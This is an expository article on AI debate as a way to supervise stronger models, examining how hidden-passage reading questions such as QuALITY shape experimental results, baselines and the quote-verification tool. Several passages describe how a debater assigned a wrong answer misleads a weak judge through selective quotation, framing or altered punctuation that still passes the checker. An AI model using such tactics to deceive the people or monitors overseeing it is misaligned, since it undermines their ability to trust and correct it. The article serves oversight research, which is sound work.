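# How the choice of questions shapes the results of AI debate experiments

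## What is a debate experiment, and what does it need from its questions?

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor cannot settle alone. Two systems argue for different answers, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, decides which to believe. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it at OpenAI, in *AI safety via debate*, as a way of training systems more capable than the people who oversee them. Researchers have since tested debate on questions with known answers, with conflicting results. According to the summary of this work in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debate has tended to help judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, and much less reliably when everyone saw the same material. The choice of questions may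 therefore account for a good part of the disagreement.

Debate was proposed because people may not be able to judge a model's outputs well enough to train it. Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. Irving and colleagues describe tasks of increasing difficulty, from those a person can demonstrate, to those a person can only recognise when they are done well (such as a robot's backflip), to those where the flaw in an answer is too subtle for the person to spot. A second system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might also be wrong, so something has to criticise the criticism, and continuing this process to its end gives a debate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety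 and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives the example of a contract several thousand pages long. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to check all of it, but if an opposing system points to a few lines that defeat the client's purpose, a person can judge those lines quickly.

### The original game

In the 2018 version of debate, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, then a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and the other agent loses. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game, which Irving and colleagues say must be tested by experiment in each setting.

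They illustrate their hope for debate with a mathematical example. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers lie below some enormous number, and also gives counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half counts must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half and commits to new counts, Bob again picks a false one, and so on until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. If the limit has *n* binary digits, the range holds up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> numbers, but the debate takes only about *n* steps, and the judge does nothing harder than addition and one primality test. More generally, with perfect players and a judge limited to polynomial time, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. A judge who checks a single proposed solution can settle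 only problems in the (presumably smaller) class NP. They call this an analogy, since nobody expects real models to play perfectly or real judges to behave like algorithms.

Experiments depart from this game in two ways that matter for the questions. The original rules let both agents give the same answer, so neither has to lie. Most experiments instead assign one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one. Irving and colleagues did this in their first test, reasoning that if the honest player beats any liar, honesty is the best strategy and a fully trained agent would adopt it. Most experiments also don't train the debaters. They tell people or existing models to debate and count how often the judge picks the right answer. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) points out that the theory offers guarantees only for debaters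 whose training on the judge's verdicts has converged, so judge accuracy in an untrained debate is a stand-in for how well debate would work with trained debaters.

### One trial, run three ways

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) ran trials in which human debaters, many of them from New York University's debating team, debated questions about long science-fiction stories. An invented example is the question of why a ship's captain turns back before reaching a colony. The right answer is that she has discovered that the distress call was forged. The distractor, or wrong option, is that the ship was running out of fuel.

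The judge sees the question and both options but never the story, and begins by writing down a probability for each, perhaps 50/50. The debaters, who have read the story, write opening statements at the same time. Each has 750 characters, of which up to 250 may be passages copied from the story, and the interface highlights these so that the judge knows they are genuine. (Such a passage is a verified quote.) The fuel debater quotes the engineer grumbling about the reserve tank. The forgery debater quotes the captain comparing two signatures. The judge sees neither statement until both are in, because liars often took longer to write theirs. The judge then comments, asks questions, revises the probabilities, and either stops or pays for another round. The judge's score is

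log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the final probability on the right answer and *t* the number of times the judge chose to continue. Stopping at once with 80% on the right answer scores about −0.32; stopping with 80% on the wrong one scores −2.32. The charge for extra rounds keeps the judge from waiting until the debaters have quoted the whole story.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models as debaters. Each debate had three rounds, with each argument capped at 150 words. Model judges read every transcript twice, with the answers swapped the second time, because the models favoured the answer in a certain position.

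In consultancy, the comparison protocol that Michael and colleagues introduced, the judge faces a single adviser who is randomly assigned an answer to defend. In the captain's trial, an adviser assigned "fuel" might quote the engineer, leave out the signatures, and avoid the judge's question about other motives. The adviser gets twice a debater's character limits, so that the judge reads about as much per round as in a debate. The design imitates a bad case of RLHF, in which a single expert tries to sound right to someone who cannot check.

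Consultancy is easy for debate to beat because the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time. Suppose the judge follows the adviser with probability *f*, whether the adviser is right or wrong. Accuracy is then ½*f* + ½(1 − *f*), which is one half for every value of *f*. Changing how much the judge trusts the adviser therefore has no effect on accuracy unless the judge can tell good advice from bad, and a judge who would have scored 60% alone loses ten points by deferring completely. *Confirmation bias* (2025) counts consultancy among the set-ups that may induce automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive advisers made judges less accurate. Kenton and colleagues concede that the 50/50 assignment probably makes consultancy a weak baseline. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery,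 2025) argues that a win over consultancy amounts to finding that judges do better when they hear both sides than when they hear only one side, which is wrong half the time.

In open consultancy the adviser argues for the answer it believes. Our adviser, having read the story, would defend the forged distress call, and the judge would probably agree. Kenton and colleagues got this condition without new runs, by keeping only the consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) prefer it as the cleaner baseline, because the adviser no longer performs worse from being made to argue for false answers. But it has the opposite bias. If the adviser picks the right answer nine times in ten, a judge who believes everything scores 90%, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues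 observe that believing everything is the same as having no oversight. Today's models mostly try to answer correctly, but the systems that debate is meant for might not.

They propose replacing judge accuracy with a measure of how much better a truthful agent does than a lying one. If the judge gives the right answer probability 0.8 after hearing an agent argue for it, and gives the wrong answer probability 0.6 after hearing an agent argue for that, the difference in log scores is ln 0.8 − ln 0.6, or about 0.29. This measure requires no assumption about how often advisers lie. Most debate experiments still report accuracy, so it helps to see both forms of consultancy beside it.

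### Baselines and the gap recovered

An accuracy of 76% means little until one knows what the judge would have scored without the debate. The no-help baseline is the judge's accuracy from the question and answer options alone. Where there is a source text, the full-text ceiling is the judge's accuracy after reading it. Khan and colleagues place debate between the two with a ratio:

gap recovered = (accuracy with debate − no-help baseline) ÷ (full-text ceiling − no-help baseline)

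In an invented example, a judge is right 55% of the time without help and 76% of the time with debate, and the ceiling is 90%. The gap recovered is 21 ÷ 35, or 60%. If the questions were easier to guess, so that the no-help baseline rose to 70% while the other two figures stayed the same, the gap recovered would drop to 6 ÷ 20, or 30%, even though the judge would be right just as often with debate. With a baseline of 85% and the same ceiling, a change of one percentage point in accuracy with debate would change the gap recovered by 20 percentage points.

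Studies also use different ends for the scale. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on maths problems and report that debate recovered 45% of the gap. Their lower end is the peak accuracy of a model trained on a judge's verdicts without debate (72.6%), and their upper end is the peak accuracy of a model trained on the true answers (77.3%). The model trained with debate reached 74.7%, so the 45% is a gain of about two percentage points. This figure describes the accuracy of the trained model's own answers, whereas the formula above describes the accuracy of a judge's verdicts.

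When the debaters have a text that the judge lacks, the no-help baseline is easy to beat. As Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues note, a judge who sees a debate has received more information than a judge who doesn't, so any other way of giving the judge the quotes would produce some of the same gain.

### Three kinds of gap between debaters and judge

Experimenters don't yet have superhuman debaters, so Irving and colleagues suggested giving the debaters a source that the judge cannot see, using extra knowledge as a substitute for greater ability. Khan and colleagues call this the information-asymmetric set-up, or an information gap for short. In their capability-asymmetric set-up, or capability gap, everyone sees the same material but the debaters are stronger models than the judge. In the symmetric set-up, debaters and judge have the same ability and information, and the experiment tests whether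 a model can improve its own answers by arguing with itself. That is a reasonable goal, but the result is little guide to supervising a stronger system. Khan and colleagues recommend comparing debate with consultancy when there is an information gap. In the other two set-ups, debate has to beat the judge model's own best attempt at the question.

An information gap is easy to create and leaves the judge's reasoning intact. Kenton and colleagues object that future systems will probably differ from people in mathematics, logic and creativity as well as in what they have read. A capability gap comes closer to that difference, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that a weak judge may be unable to follow the arguments at all, which would make its verdicts mostly noise. A capability gap is also harder to measure. Carro and colleagues rely on general leaderboards to show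 that their debater, Claude Opus 4.5, outranks their model judges. Elasky and colleagues test both the debater and the judge on the puzzles under debate. In one pairing, working alone, the debater solved 62.5% and the judge 12.5%. Testing on the debated puzzles seems better, since a model can lead a leaderboard and have no advantage on a particular set of questions. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues add a gap in tools by giving a calculator to the debaters but not to the judge.

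### What a question must supply

The protocol determines most of what makes a question usable. Researchers need a known right answer to score the judge, even though debate is meant for tasks where nobody has one. In the 2026 training study, Kenton and colleagues chose maths so that they could measure errors, but kept the true answers out of the debate training because anyone who had such answers in practice would train on them directly. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) uses subjective questions, which allow researchers to study persuasion but not to tell whether a judge ended up right. Elasky and colleagues surveyed the available benchmarks and found few suitable ones, since most were either noisily labelled or so easy for current models that they left little room for improvement. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) goes beyond an answer key by pairing expert-checked solutions with flawed ones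 in which the errors are marked, so that researchers can see whether a judge rejected a bad solution for its actual flaw.

The judge must be unable to answer the question alone. Otherwise, as Khan and colleagues say, the judge can disregard the debate entirely. The debaters must be able to find the answer, and the honest one must be able to make the case for it within the debate's limits. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes questions that fail this last requirement because the truth depends on many separate features. The honest debater has to reveal them all, while the opponent only has to avoid helping.

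Experimenters assign each debater a side, so the wrong answer must be one that a debater can defend. Otherwise that debater tends to concede, and the judge scores well without weighing any arguments. Elasky and colleagues avoid this problem by letting one model propose its own answer and a critic agree or disagree. The wrong answers are then the proposer's real mistakes, so the questions have to be hard enough that it gets some wrong.

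Finally, the judge needs evidence that a liar cannot fake. Irving and colleagues remark that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. In the captain's trial, verified quotes provide this evidence. Without them, the fuel debater could falsely claim that the tank was empty.

It is hard for one question to meet all of these requirements. Another invented example is "Is 2,021 a prime number?" It is not, and a researcher can confirm this in seconds because 43 × 47 = 2,021. But the judge can check the answer just as easily once one debater gives the two factors, and the other debater has no way to rebut it. A patient judge could even find the answer without a debater by trying the fourteen primes up to 43, so the no-help baseline would be close to 100%.

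Using a bigger number fixes only part of this. If the researchers multiply two ten-digit primes and ask whether the product is prime, they know the answer, debaters with a computer can find it, and a judge working by hand will not. But one line of multiplication still refutes "prime", and a lone adviser assigned the right answer could have written the same line. A question of interpretation, such as whether a narrator is lying, gives both sides plenty to argue, but it makes the researchers less sure of their answer key. Hiding a text from the judge seems to solve the problem, because the researchers can check the key against the whole text while the judge sees only extracts. The judge may then be as able as the researchers and still not know the answer.

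## Why did reading comprehension with a hidden passage become the standard test?

The earliest debate experiment hid a picture from the judge rather than a passage. Irving and colleagues used MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. Two debaters see a digit, for example a 5. The honest one claims it is a 5 and the liar claims it is an 8. They take turns revealing one pixel at a time until the judge has seen four or six. They choose which pixels to reveal but cannot misreport them. The judge is a small neural network trained to recognise digits from a few randomly picked pixels. It chooses whichever of the two claimed digits fits the revealed pixels better.

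Given six random pixels and no debate, this judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters picked the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. Part of this gain may come from the format, because the judge chooses among ten digits without a debate and between two with one. In another version, the liar did not have to name a digit in advance and won if the judge settled on any wrong one. The judge again chose among all ten digits, so these results are easier to compare with those from random pixels. The honest debater won 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Irving and colleagues explain the drop differently, saying that a liar who can change the story partway through has more ways to win.

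The debaters here were a search program that tried thousands of continuations before each move and had full access to the judge, so they probably played nearly as well as the game allows. None of the later experiments on text had debaters close to this level. The lies that still worked were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9, probably because debaters could reveal only pixels that belonged to the digit. An honest debater therefore couldn't point to a blank spot where an 8 would have a stroke.

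Irving and colleagues also built a website for playing a similar game. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, argue in ordinary language about which it is, and may each reveal a single pixel to the judge. In informal play, they found it extremely difficult to lie. If the honest debater says a spot is the cat's green eye, the liar has to invent something else green, such as a blade of grass, and then explain why there is no green above or below it. They suggested playing the same game with a Wikipedia page and a budget of one word. The hidden-passage debate replaces the page with a short story and the word with a few sentences of quotation. It still needed questions that have a definite answer for anyone who reads the whole text but are hard to answer without it.

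### A reading test built for another purpose

Researchers at New York University had already made such questions for reasons unrelated to debate. Most language models could then take in only a few hundred words at a time, and Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built *QuALITY* (Question Answering with Long Input Texts, Yes!) to test models that could handle more. They objected that a short excerpt was often enough to answer the questions in earlier datasets, and that the best-known dataset of long texts relied on summaries.

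Twenty-two hired writers, most with degrees or work experience in literature or teaching, wrote the questions. Each writer read a whole text of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words and wrote ten questions about it, with four answer options each. One question is "What is Russell's greatest fear?", and the options are being disappointed, losing his mind, being lost and alone (the right answer), and living forever.

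Two groups of annotators then checked every question. In a speed test, five people read the question and the options, had 40 seconds to skim or search the text, and then had five more seconds to answer. Another three to five people read the text with no time limit and answered all the questions on it. After each question, they also said whether it was answerable and unambiguous, how much of the text a reader needed to answer it, and which wrong option was the best distractor. Writers earned bonuses for questions that most of the speed group missed and the untimed group got right.

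Pang and colleagues threw out any question on which the untimed annotators reached no majority answer, and any that most of them thought ambiguous or unanswerable. This left 6,737 of 7,620 questions. Most of the speed group had answered 3,360 of these wrongly, and those questions make up the half called QuALITY-HARD. The question about Russell is in the easy half. As a check, three new annotators answered each of 367 sampled questions. Their majority vote matched the answer key 93.5% of the time, and 89.1% on the hard questions. The best model tested scored 55.4%. Always picking the option that shared the most words with the text scored 26.6%, hardly better than chance.

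For a debate experiment, the two rounds of checking matter more than the models' poor scores. The untimed readers' results show that the text determines the answer, and the speed group's results show that a keyword search usually isn't enough to find it. The best-distractor ratings identify a plausible wrong answer for the second debater to defend.

But these ratings are much less reliable than the answer key. Pang and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. The median was 0.71 for the answers, but only 0.21 for the best distractor and 0.12 for the amount of text needed. Debate researchers later used both of the weaker ratings to choose their questions.

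### From four options to two

Most debate experiments on QuALITY use a small part of it. Khan and colleagues, whose account of their selection is unusually detailed, took only short stories from Project Gutenberg, an online library of public-domain books. They kept a question if it passed five filters:

1. Every untimed annotator chose the right answer.
2. Fewer than half of the speed group did.
3. Every untimed annotator called the question answerable and unambiguous.
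4. The untimed annotators' average rating of how much text one needs was at least 1.5. (The lowest of the four possible ratings is "only a sentence or two".)
5. The answer that the question's writer had marked as right was also the annotators' majority answer.

Michael and colleagues had made a similar selection. They cared about the amount of text because they wanted to avoid questions that a debater could resolve with a single quote.

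The filters pick out questions that careful readers always get right and hurried readers mostly get wrong. This makes for a clean experiment, but it also helps the honest debater, who always defends an answer that convinced everyone who read the whole story. Nobody could apply these filters to the questions that debate is ultimately meant for, because the screening needs people who can read and understand all of the evidence.

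A debate also needs two answers, and QuALITY offers four. Khan and colleagues kept the right answer and the best distractor. For the experiments with human judges, they also read every question and dropped those that no longer made sense with two options, such as questions where one answer was "all of the above". Because people remember stories, they used only one question from each, which left 200 usable questions.

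*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) gives an example of the result in a debate over the question "Why is the family travelling together?" One debater argues that they are missionaries who want to colonise new planets, and quotes a character called Reba, who expects "a good-sized community built up". The other argues that they want to make money, and quotes Grampa boasting of the hundred million dollars that his relatives hope to inherit. Neither quote settles the question, and a judge who has not read the story can't easily tell which one is irrelevant.

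According to Khan and colleagues, one of the main attractions of the reading comprehension dataset is that debaters can argue persuasively for wrong answers. On exam questions and maths problems, models often could not do this, and the debater assigned the wrong answer would concede or admit to the errors it had introduced. Changing the prompts did not help. But a long story contains many lines that seem to support the wrong answer, so the debater can make a case by quoting selectively.

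Other researchers have converted the questions differently. Kenton and colleagues (2024) describe pairing the right answer with a randomly chosen wrong one as their general method for multiple-choice datasets. A random wrong answer is presumably easier to reject than the one annotators found most tempting, so two experiments on QuALITY may differ in difficulty.

Even reducing the answer options from four to two may affect the results. In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) points out that a judge given four options would read four arguments and so learn more about the passage. Radhakrishnan guessed that judges would do worse with four options in absolute terms, but better relative to some of the baselines.

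### Why old science fiction?

Pang and colleagues needed long texts with permissive licences, and did not pick them with debate in mind. Of their 381 texts, 285 came from Project Gutenberg. Most of these stories are science fiction, and most date from the 1950s to the 1970s. The remaining texts are mainly articles from *Slate*, an American magazine.

The stories suited debate better than the articles. A judge who knows some economics might guess what a *Slate* columnist was arguing, but knowledge of the real world doesn't reveal why an invented family is travelling through space. The stories are also old enough that Khan and colleagues thought their human judges were unlikely to have read them. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, the judges' opening probabilities lay between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates, which suggests that they could seldom guess the answer beforehand.

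The age of the stories is less of a safeguard against prior knowledge when the judge is a model. Public-domain texts are easy to collect, and Michael and colleagues think GPT-4 probably saw these stories in training. This doesn't matter when GPT-4 is a debater, since debaters get the story anyway, but a model judge might remember the plot. This is one reason Khan and colleagues measured how well their judges did without any help.

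Another drawback of fiction, which Michael and colleagues list among the limits of their study, is that their judges had no opinion about the question before the debate. People who judge a medical or political question usually do, and an experiment on little-known short stories can't show whether debate would change their minds.

### The results that established it

In two earlier experiments on QuALITY, shorter debates between people had not made judges more accurate. Michael and colleagues tried again with longer debates and better debaters. Their 19 participants, who each served as both debater and judge, were 12 undergraduates from NYU's debating team, six members of the research team, and a master's student with years of training in Jewish legal reasoning. They also ran trials with GPT-4 as the debater or adviser, always with a human judge. In all, they collected 413 debates and consultancies.

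With human debaters, judges were right 84% of the time, against 74% in consultancy. With GPT-4, they were right 78% of the time in debate and 80% in consultancy, a difference too small to mean anything. GPT-4 seems to have been bad at defending wrong answers. When it advised the judge and argued for the wrong answer, judges were still right 87% of the time, compared with 74% when it argued for the right one. When human advisers argued for the wrong answer, judges were right 60% of the time.

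The results look more modest when measured by the judges' scores, which include a penalty for each extra round. A judge who declares 50/50 and stops immediately scores −1. The average score was −0.89 in human debate and between −1.16 and −1.24 in the other three conditions. Human debate was therefore the only condition in which judges did better on average than if they had given up at the start.

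The ten-point lead of human debate over human consultancy is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the test treats the trials as independent although many of them share a story. Michael and colleagues also introduced consultancy in June 2023, four months after they began collecting debates, and the group of participants changed in the meantime. Their further checks control for some of this. They also suggest that as debaters become more skilled, from GPT-4 to people, debate gets better and consultancy gets worse. The averages fit this, but they cover only two levels of skill, and neither GPT-4 result differed significantly from the human ones.

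Radhakrishnan, at Anthropic, wanted to know whether models at the level of Claude 2 could be used for debate research. Earlier attempts at the company had failed because the models lost coherence over several rounds and did not engage with their opponents. Radhakrishnan therefore had each debater write a single argument, with verified quotes, without seeing the other side's. Training rewarded each argument according to how strongly the judge, also a model, preferred its answer to the other one, while the judge learned from the right answers.

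Over 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on 500 held-out questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge trained on the same questions without seeing any arguments stayed at about 67%. The rise seems to come from training the judge rather than from better debaters, because the figures for each version of the judge pool debaters of all strengths. Radhakrishnan found no strong effect of debater strength on the judge's accuracy.

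Khan and colleagues did find one, and their study probably did the most to make the hidden passage the usual test. Their strongest debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo. For each turn the model wrote 16 versions of its argument, and the debater used the one that another copy of the model rated most persuasive. A GPT-4-Turbo judge, which could not see the story, was right 76% of the time after a debate. It was right 48% of the time without help, 54% after consultancy, and 92.5% when it could read the story itself. Using the unrounded 75.6% for debate, the gap recovered is

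(75.6 − 48) ÷ (92.5 − 48) = 27.6 ÷ 44.5 ≈ 0.62.

Debate therefore took the judge about 62% of the way from guessing to reading the story, and consultancy about 13%.

Human judges did better, answering 88% of questions correctly after a debate, 78% after consultancy and 60% without help. Their gap recovered is harder to calculate because Khan and colleagues did not test people who had read the stories. For that ceiling they used the 89% that Pang and colleagues report for hard questions, though they expect the true figure to be higher because their own filters are stricter. Debate recovered 97% of the gap (28 ÷ 29) if the ceiling is 89%, and 70% (28 ÷ 40) if it is 100%.

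The 60% and 88% in the human comparison also come from different questions, the first from a batch of 24 and the second from a batch of 47. The questions could therefore explain some of the difference, but probably not much. Accuracy in debate stayed between 86% and 92% across all of their experiments with human judges and GPT-4 debaters, even though the questions, prompts and word limits varied.

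To study the effect of skill, Khan and colleagues held a tournament among 20 debaters of different strengths. Debaters won more easily with the right answer than with the wrong one, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive debaters. When copies of the same debater argued with each other, the judge was more accurate if the debater was more persuasive. Irving and colleagues had hoped for this pattern when they said that lying should be harder than refuting a lie. But Khan and colleagues caution that developers had trained all of these models to be honest, and that a model skilled at deception might do better with the wrong answer.

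Selecting persuasive arguments is only a stand-in for training a debater to win. Arnesen and colleagues trained a debater from Llama 3 8B, a small open model that others had adapted to read long texts. It first learned from the transcripts that Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues had collected, then debated against itself on 1,252 QuALITY questions. At each turn it wrote two speeches for the same side, and the training made it more likely to produce speeches like the one that left the judge more confident in the debater's answer. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the team had trained on human verdicts, because the ordinary version was overconfident and agreed with a lone adviser 72% of the time.

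On 433 hard questions, the judge was four percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the same model before self-play. The gain is small but very unlikely to be due to chance, and the training did not use the correct answers. Training an adviser to win at consultancy did not produce a similar gain. The trained debaters also quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before training, while the trained advisers quoted 70% fewer.

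Arnesen and colleagues also compared debate with stronger versions of consultancy. Across all stages of training, the judge was right an average of 68% of the time in ordinary consultancy and 77% in debate. Accuracy was 72% when the judge heard an adviser for each answer separately and the researchers averaged its two verdicts. It was 75% when the judge read both advisers' speeches together, though neither adviser had seen the other's. Most of debate's nine-point lead over ordinary consultancy thus comes from the judge hearing a case for both answers.

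### Which later studies kept the hidden story?

By early 2024 researchers had practical reasons to stay with QuALITY. Khan and colleagues had tried exam questions with no hidden information, found almost no benefit from debate, and recommended QuALITY to others. They add that a hidden text lets researchers use the strongest available model as the judge, whereas a capability gap requires a weaker one, and weaker models were poor at weighing arguments. Radhakrishnan also expected experiments with an information gap to be easier to get working with the models of the time.

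The experiments also built on one another. Samuel Bowman, a researcher at NYU and Anthropic, co-wrote the QuALITY paper and the studies by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues. Arnesen and colleagues could train their debater because transcripts of QuALITY debates already existed. Kenton and colleagues based their prompts on those of Khan and colleagues wherever they could. A researcher who chose another dataset could not have drawn on much of this earlier work.

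Kenton and colleagues kept QuALITY in 2024 as only one of nine tasks. They also hid text from the judge in two others, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about short articles) and a version of the science exam GPQA in which only the debaters could read an explanation of the answer. In the other six, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. They found that stronger debaters raised the judge's accuracy less, and less consistently, than in the work of Khan and colleagues, and suspect that the earlier result may not carry over well to tasks other than QuALITY.

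*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) follows Kenton and colleagues' set-up to study how performance in debate changes as models become more capable. Performance changed in a similar way on QuALITY and on PrOntoQA, a set of artificial logic problems, but was mostly flat on BoolQ. Kenton and colleagues had noted that a judge may not need BoolQ's articles to answer its questions, which might partly explain the flat results.

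Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, kept the hard questions and the hidden story to compare two ways of selecting debating instructions: by whether they won debates, or by whether they helped the judge find the right answer. Each method ran for 20 generations and discarded the weaker half of the instructions each time. The drop in accuracy on new questions was smaller by up to 13.94% when instructions were selected for winning. The story was hidden so that the judge had to rely on the arguments rather than background knowledge. *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025) also hides the source but returns to pictures, with debaters describing an image to a "blind" judge.

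Judges tend to have no prior opinions about the old stories in QuALITY. This had recommended the dataset, but other researchers moved away from it because they needed judges who already held views. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) uses claims about COVID-19 and climate change, on which judges already have opinions. Carro and colleagues wrote their own claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, and arranged for about half of the judges to start out with a mistaken belief about the topic.

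Researchers who wanted a gap in ability between debaters and judge moved to mathematics, code and logic. Kenton and colleagues trained debaters on maths problems in 2026. Elasky and colleagues chose programming problems and visual puzzles, and showed the judge both the problem and the proposed answer. They kept no source hidden from the judge because they suspect that some of the gains on QuALITY came from finding evidence in the story rather than from checking answers better.

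## Does the hidden passage test argument or the retrieval of evidence?

Suppose in the captain's trial, the debater for the forged distress call quotes the captain saying that the signatures don't match. The judge may need nothing more, and a search tool that returned the same line would have helped just as much. If most of the gain on QuALITY comes from lines like this, the gain is weak evidence that debaters expose each other's errors. Elasky and colleagues are suspicious of these gains because debate's advantage over consultancy shrinks when the judge can see the passage.

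Retrieval can be part of debate. In Irving and colleagues' digit game, the debaters only revealed pixels after stating their claims, and a system that finds the few lines that matter in a huge contract would be useful even if it argued badly. But the case for debate also depends on judges being able to follow an argument about evidence that both sides accept, and using a search tool gives them no practice at that.

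### Judges who could read some of the passage

The two early experiments that found no benefit from debate on QuALITY are relevant to this worry because they separated the evidence from the arguments. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to read whole passages and argue for one of two answers. Each argument was limited to 500 characters and came with one to three snippets copied from the text. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and a larger one if that answer was wrong.

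The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds with the full passage. They saw the passage alone, the passage with both sides' snippets, or the passage with snippets and arguments. Clicking on a snippet took them to its place in the text. Workers rotated through the three conditions but never saw the same question twice.

Workers did best with snippets and no arguments. On about half of the questions, the wrong answer had fooled hurried readers and careful readers had judged it the best distractor. On these, workers were right 68.0% of the time with the passage alone, 73.3% with snippets, and 71.7% with snippets and arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the remaining questions. In a follow-up survey, workers who said they read the snippets had been more accurate than those who did not, but reading the arguments made no difference. Of the 91 who replied, 21 said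 they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading.

The number of snippets also influenced workers, apart from the information in them. Each additional snippet attached to an answer made workers 2.8 percentage points more likely to choose it, or 4.2 points when they also saw the arguments. Some workers may have treated a longer list of quotations as a sign of a better case.

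One possible reason for the failure was that neither writer had responded to the other, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). This time they kept only the better half of 32 judges, gave them five minutes per judgment, and let them abstain. They left out the condition without snippets because their earlier experiment had already shown that snippets help.

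Judges who saw only snippets were right 74.8% of the time after both the first and second rounds. Judges who also saw arguments were right 72.8% of the time after the first round and 72.2% after the second. The bonuses made it better for judges to abstain if they were less than 60% sure. Raising that threshold to 75% lowered all of these figures, but judges with arguments still did no better than judges without them. None of the differences between the two groups was statistically significant.

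Poor writing doesn't seem to explain this. When the researchers rated a sample, the arguments and counter-arguments averaged more than 7 out of 10, and at least 85% of the counter-arguments clearly answered the opposing argument. The researchers also noticed that when one answer was plainly false, the writer defending the correct answer could usually point to a few key snippets. When the question asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, the two arguments were about equally convincing. Arguments may therefore have added little beyond the snippets on factual questions and been unable to settle the interpretive ones.

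Michael and colleagues give several reasons why their debates succeeded where these failed. Their judges could question the debaters and prolong the debate, so a debater who lied always risked a rebuttal. Their judges also could not see the story, whereas a reader with 90 seconds and highlighted snippets may learn more by skimming than from what the debaters write, and so pay little attention to the arguments. This is a reasonable defence of the later results, but if debate helps only when the judge cannot look at the text, then much of its benefit probably comes from supplying text.

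### How the quote checker works

In Khan and colleagues' experiments, debaters mark anything they present as a quotation. A program converts the quotation and the story to lower case, removes punctuation, and looks for an exact match. It labels the quotation as verified if it finds one and as unverified if it doesn't. It ignores unmarked quotations. Judges are told to trust only verified quotations, but Khan and colleagues found that model judges sometimes believed the others anyway.

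Kenton and colleagues used much the same tool but asked debaters for "passages" instead of "quotes". When asked for quotes, their models had looked for lines of dialogue and often extracted nothing from articles without characters.

Khan and colleagues point out that without a quote checker, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a rival story in which that answer is right. The checker lets the honest debater ask why the opponent has quoted nothing from the passage to support that story.

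The checker confirms only that certain words appear in a certain order. The judge can't learn from it who is speaking, whether that character is lying, or whether the next page reverses what was said. Because the checker ignores punctuation, a debater could in principle turn a character's question into a statement and still pass. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) makes the more general point that even when a protocol forces every report to be accurate, a debater may still be able to influence how the judge interprets the evidence through framing and the choice of what else to reveal.

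An example from the two-turn study shows that a genuine quotation can settle little. The question asks what an alien ship's main concern is. The right answer is to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the line in which the ship pleads that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. One writer inferred that masters who want undamaged captives are probably bounty hunters. The best reply was that the story never mentions bounty hunters, but no quotation can prove that.

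### Taking away the quotes, the arguments or the later rounds

Khan and colleagues tested how much quotes contribute by having their GPT-4-Turbo debaters use only quotes, only arguments, or both. The GPT-4-Turbo judge was most accurate with quotes alone and least accurate with arguments alone, in both debate and consultancy. They conclude that prose of any kind helps the side with the wrong answer. They still used both in their main experiments because the combination is more natural for human readers and closer to how people use language models.

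This is the strongest evidence for the retrieval reading, but it has two gaps. The arguments-only version removed both the quotes and the checker, so we can't tell how much the judge gained from seeing the story's words and how much from knowing they were genuine. In the quotes-only version, two debaters still chose quotes for opposite answers, so it shows that the judge did better without their commentary, but not that the judge would have done as well with a single neutral search.

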